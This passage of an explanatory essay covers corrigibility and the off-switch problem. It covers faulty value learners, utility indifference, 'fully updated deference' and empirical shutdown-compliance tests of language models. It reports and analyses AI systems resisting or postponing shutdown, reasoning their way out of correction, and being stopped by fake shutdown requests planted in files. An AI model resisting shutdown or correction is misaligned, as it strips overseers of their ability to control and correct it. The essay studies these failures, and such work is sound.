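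This works only if the learner can't avoid the point where people can stop it. A faulty learner that knows about the hard-coding expects to lose 2 or 54 by shutting down, so it will take another route if one is available. Carey considers two changes to the reward that might prevent this:

| Design, with shutdown hard-coded | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No way around the off switch | The person can stop a faulty learner | 0.9 |
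| A way around it | A faulty learner takes it | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Learners with the correct formula shut down too | 0 |
| Shutdown pays what continuing would have paid, and avoiding the switch costs a little | A faulty learner lets the person stop it | 0.9 |
| The same payment, but avoiding the switch gains a little | A faulty learner avoids it | Negative |

The last two designs use utility indifference, which is meant to leave the learner with no preference about being shut down. Whether it works here depends on whether disabling the shutdown mechanism brings the learner a trivial loss or a trivial gain. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the learner might find another use for the resources the mechanism takes up.

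### A test for missing features

A learner could also try to detect that its hypothesis class is wrong and become more obedient, much as the robot that infers β learns less from a push it can't explain. Milli and colleagues propose a test for a robot that has no prior and picks the feature weights that make the orders so far most probable. If it has the right features, this robot should obey almost any first order, because some set of weights makes that order the best choice. The robot starts with a trial period in which it always obeys, and it checks whether it would have obeyed each order if that order had come first. If it would have disobeyed too often, it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying after the trial.

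The traveller's middle train would fail this test, as it should. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

Carey objects that the test relies on the rest of the robot's model. Suppose the robot treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person keeps ordering the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

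A very rich hypothesis class would also weaken the test, just as it weakens the warning from a low β, because almost any order would look sensible under some hypothesis.

Carey concludes only that shutdown shouldn't depend on value learning being entirely right, not that value learning is useless for safety. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. His examples show how hard it is to ensure that the system has no such incentive.

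### Fully updated deference

A learner may lose its reason to defer even without a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI system that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, none of which matches the person's actual values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example in which the system's three hypotheses are that people want a universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

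The system starts on blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. It infers that U₁ is false and now gives 50% to each of the other two. Suppose that a universe devoted to one of these objects scores 100 on the matching function and 0 on the other. Suppose the system also believes that people, left to themselves, would score 60 on whichever function is true, perhaps because they would make many things in their favourite colour. Its options look like this:

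| Option | Expected score, as the system sees it |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips | 50 |
| Make only yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is true, then maximise it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

Without the last option, the system would let people switch it off, even though by its estimate they are much worse than it is at getting what they want. With that option, it resists being switched off, because it can instead ask people their favourite colour, learn that it is red, and fill the universe with red paperclips. If V gives no value to paperclips or staples, this outcome is a disaster, yet it is a complete success under every remaining hypothesis.

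The system can resist correction before it finishes learning. If it can foresee that it will learn which function is true, it already has a reason to protect its chance to learn this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a similar limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

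Making the true utility function impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. The system defers because it believes that what people do depends on which function is true. That dependence would also let it learn about the function by watching them, and without it the system has no reason to leave the decision to them. Arbital adds that a system averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve and then acts as if it had one fixed utility function. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly argues that caution comes from expecting to learn more about the utility function, so even a very uncertain learner may not be cautious if it expects no further evidence.

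When all its hypotheses are false, a learner can become overconfident well before it has seen all the evidence. In the candid-replies example, 100 verdicts typically led the learner to favor an approval rate of 0.5 over one of 0.8 by 4,700 to 1, although both were false. Suppose a developer then tells the learner to abandon 0.5, and the learner considers this instruction 99 times as likely if 0.5 is wrong as if it is right. The odds fall only to 47 to 1, so it takes a second instruction to overturn them. After 1,000 verdicts, it would take 19 instructions to do so.

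Under the coarsened posterior described earlier, the odds would stay near 2.3 to 1 and a single instruction would be enough, provided the learner didn't discount instructions the way it discounts verdicts. Coarsening would therefore make the learner easier to correct, but the correction would move it only to 0.8, because the true hypothesis isn't in the class.

### Whether resisting would be a mistake

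Defenders of value learning reply that the example depends on leaving V out. If the person wanted red paperclips, the system would find this out and score 100 for her instead of 60, and switching it off would have been her mistake. On this view, the trouble comes from a prior that excludes the truth, and perhaps from competitive pressure to build systems that act effectively rather than systems that judge their uncertainty well, but not from uncertainty about utility as such. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, made much the same point to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published.

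Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, support part of this reply. They prove that if a system already has all the relevant information that a person has, it loses nothing by never deferring to her. Even when each has information the other lacks, always deferring can be wasteful. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether its code is "legacy" code, which suits 1.0, or "modern" code, which suits 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are:

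| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant and the person have the same goal and make no errors, yet under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

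Critics accept that a system with the right prior would do well, but they argue that uncertainty about utility leaves the original problem unsolved, because designers still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could write such a procedure and wanted some protection in case the procedure was wrong. Making the system more intelligent wouldn't provide that protection, because the prior partly determines what the system counts as a mistake.

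If every hypothesis is false, the defence depends on one being close enough. Russell argued that if the prior excludes the true function but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the achievable value, maximising that one would probably be far better than what people could achieve unaided. This is persuasive if "close" means close in the value of the outcome. But updating finds the hypothesis that best predicts what people do, and Skalse and Abate show that even a small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people currently know how to state to end up far from human values.

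A more modest defence is also available: learners may not come close to having unlimited evidence for a long time, and better models of human error might keep learned values good enough for the systems that exist at each stage. Developers would still need to be able to replace each system with the next, and a fully updated learner might resist being replaced.

### What these arguments assume about the agent

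In all these models, the agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility under its current beliefs. The off-switch result also assumes that the agent already aims for what is good for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an agent this aim is an open problem, and proposes a way to alter any goal so that an agent pursuing the altered goal accepts updates.

The number of decisions also matters. The original game ends after one, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds in which a robot has two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. If the second is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, staying on to propose it has an expected value of about 50, so the robot stays on. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this case, but the robot may still stop asking if doing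 so takes too much of her attention. The robots that disobey in this analysis mostly pause or look for more information, which is much less alarming than continuing with a plan that someone has just rejected.

Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares even moderately about people should become more willing to stop. He thinks arguments that agents would resist even when continuing would cause a catastrophe need further assumptions, for example that the agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. This is a fair objection to arguments that start from an arbitrary goal, but Carey's faulty learner cares only about the person's reward. It resists because it is confused about exactly what it should have learned from the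 request.

### Language models without an explicit posterior

A language model trained on rewards doesn't keep a list of utility functions with a probability for each. Astral Codex Ten reports the objection that the usual training method has no natural place for uncertainty about utility. Russell replied that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly. Until then, the off-switch theorem gives no assurance about these models. Carey's counterexample doesn't describe them exactly either. A programmer could reverse the sign of the reward used in training, but the trained model doesn't use an explicit reward formula when it responds to an order.

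Whether a language model accepts correction depends largely on what it has learned about instructions to stop. Thorstad criticises a theorem for assuming that training places no constraints on behaviour in new situations. He argues that in practice models generalise from similar cases, so a model that has learned to respect shutdown requests in some settings may respect them in others. Pretraining could help, since human text contains many examples of people stopping when asked.

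Later training could strengthen or weaken this tendency. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. But *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models expressed this preference in answers to questionnaires, which may not predict what a model does while working.

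Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested behaviour more directly. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and had seven models continue the sessions, running 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also tried unsigned requests, and hid fake ones in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

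| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

In the off-switch game, the robot knows who is pressing the switch. These models first had to judge whether a request was genuine, and when requests carried no signature, the models that seldom ignored real ones were often easy to stop with fake ones. But doubt about the source did not cause every failure. In the sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. Kimi, for example, confirmed a request but postponed shutdown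 because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

That looks more like a habit of finishing tasks than a calculation about three utility functions, though Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motives. The tests also covered ordinary programming work, where a model had little to gain from resisting, so they are weak evidence about fully updated deference. That problem concerns an agent that plans far ahead and expects to do better by its own standards if it keeps running. Models may fit that description better as they take on longer tasks, whether or not they represent their uncertainty explicitly.

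Carey's recommendation needs the least adjustment to apply to language models. Developers can stop the program that runs a model whether or not the model agrees, and this works even if everything the model has learned about human values is wrong. Like the hard-coded shutdown in Carey's game, it fails if the model can act somewhere the control doesn't reach.
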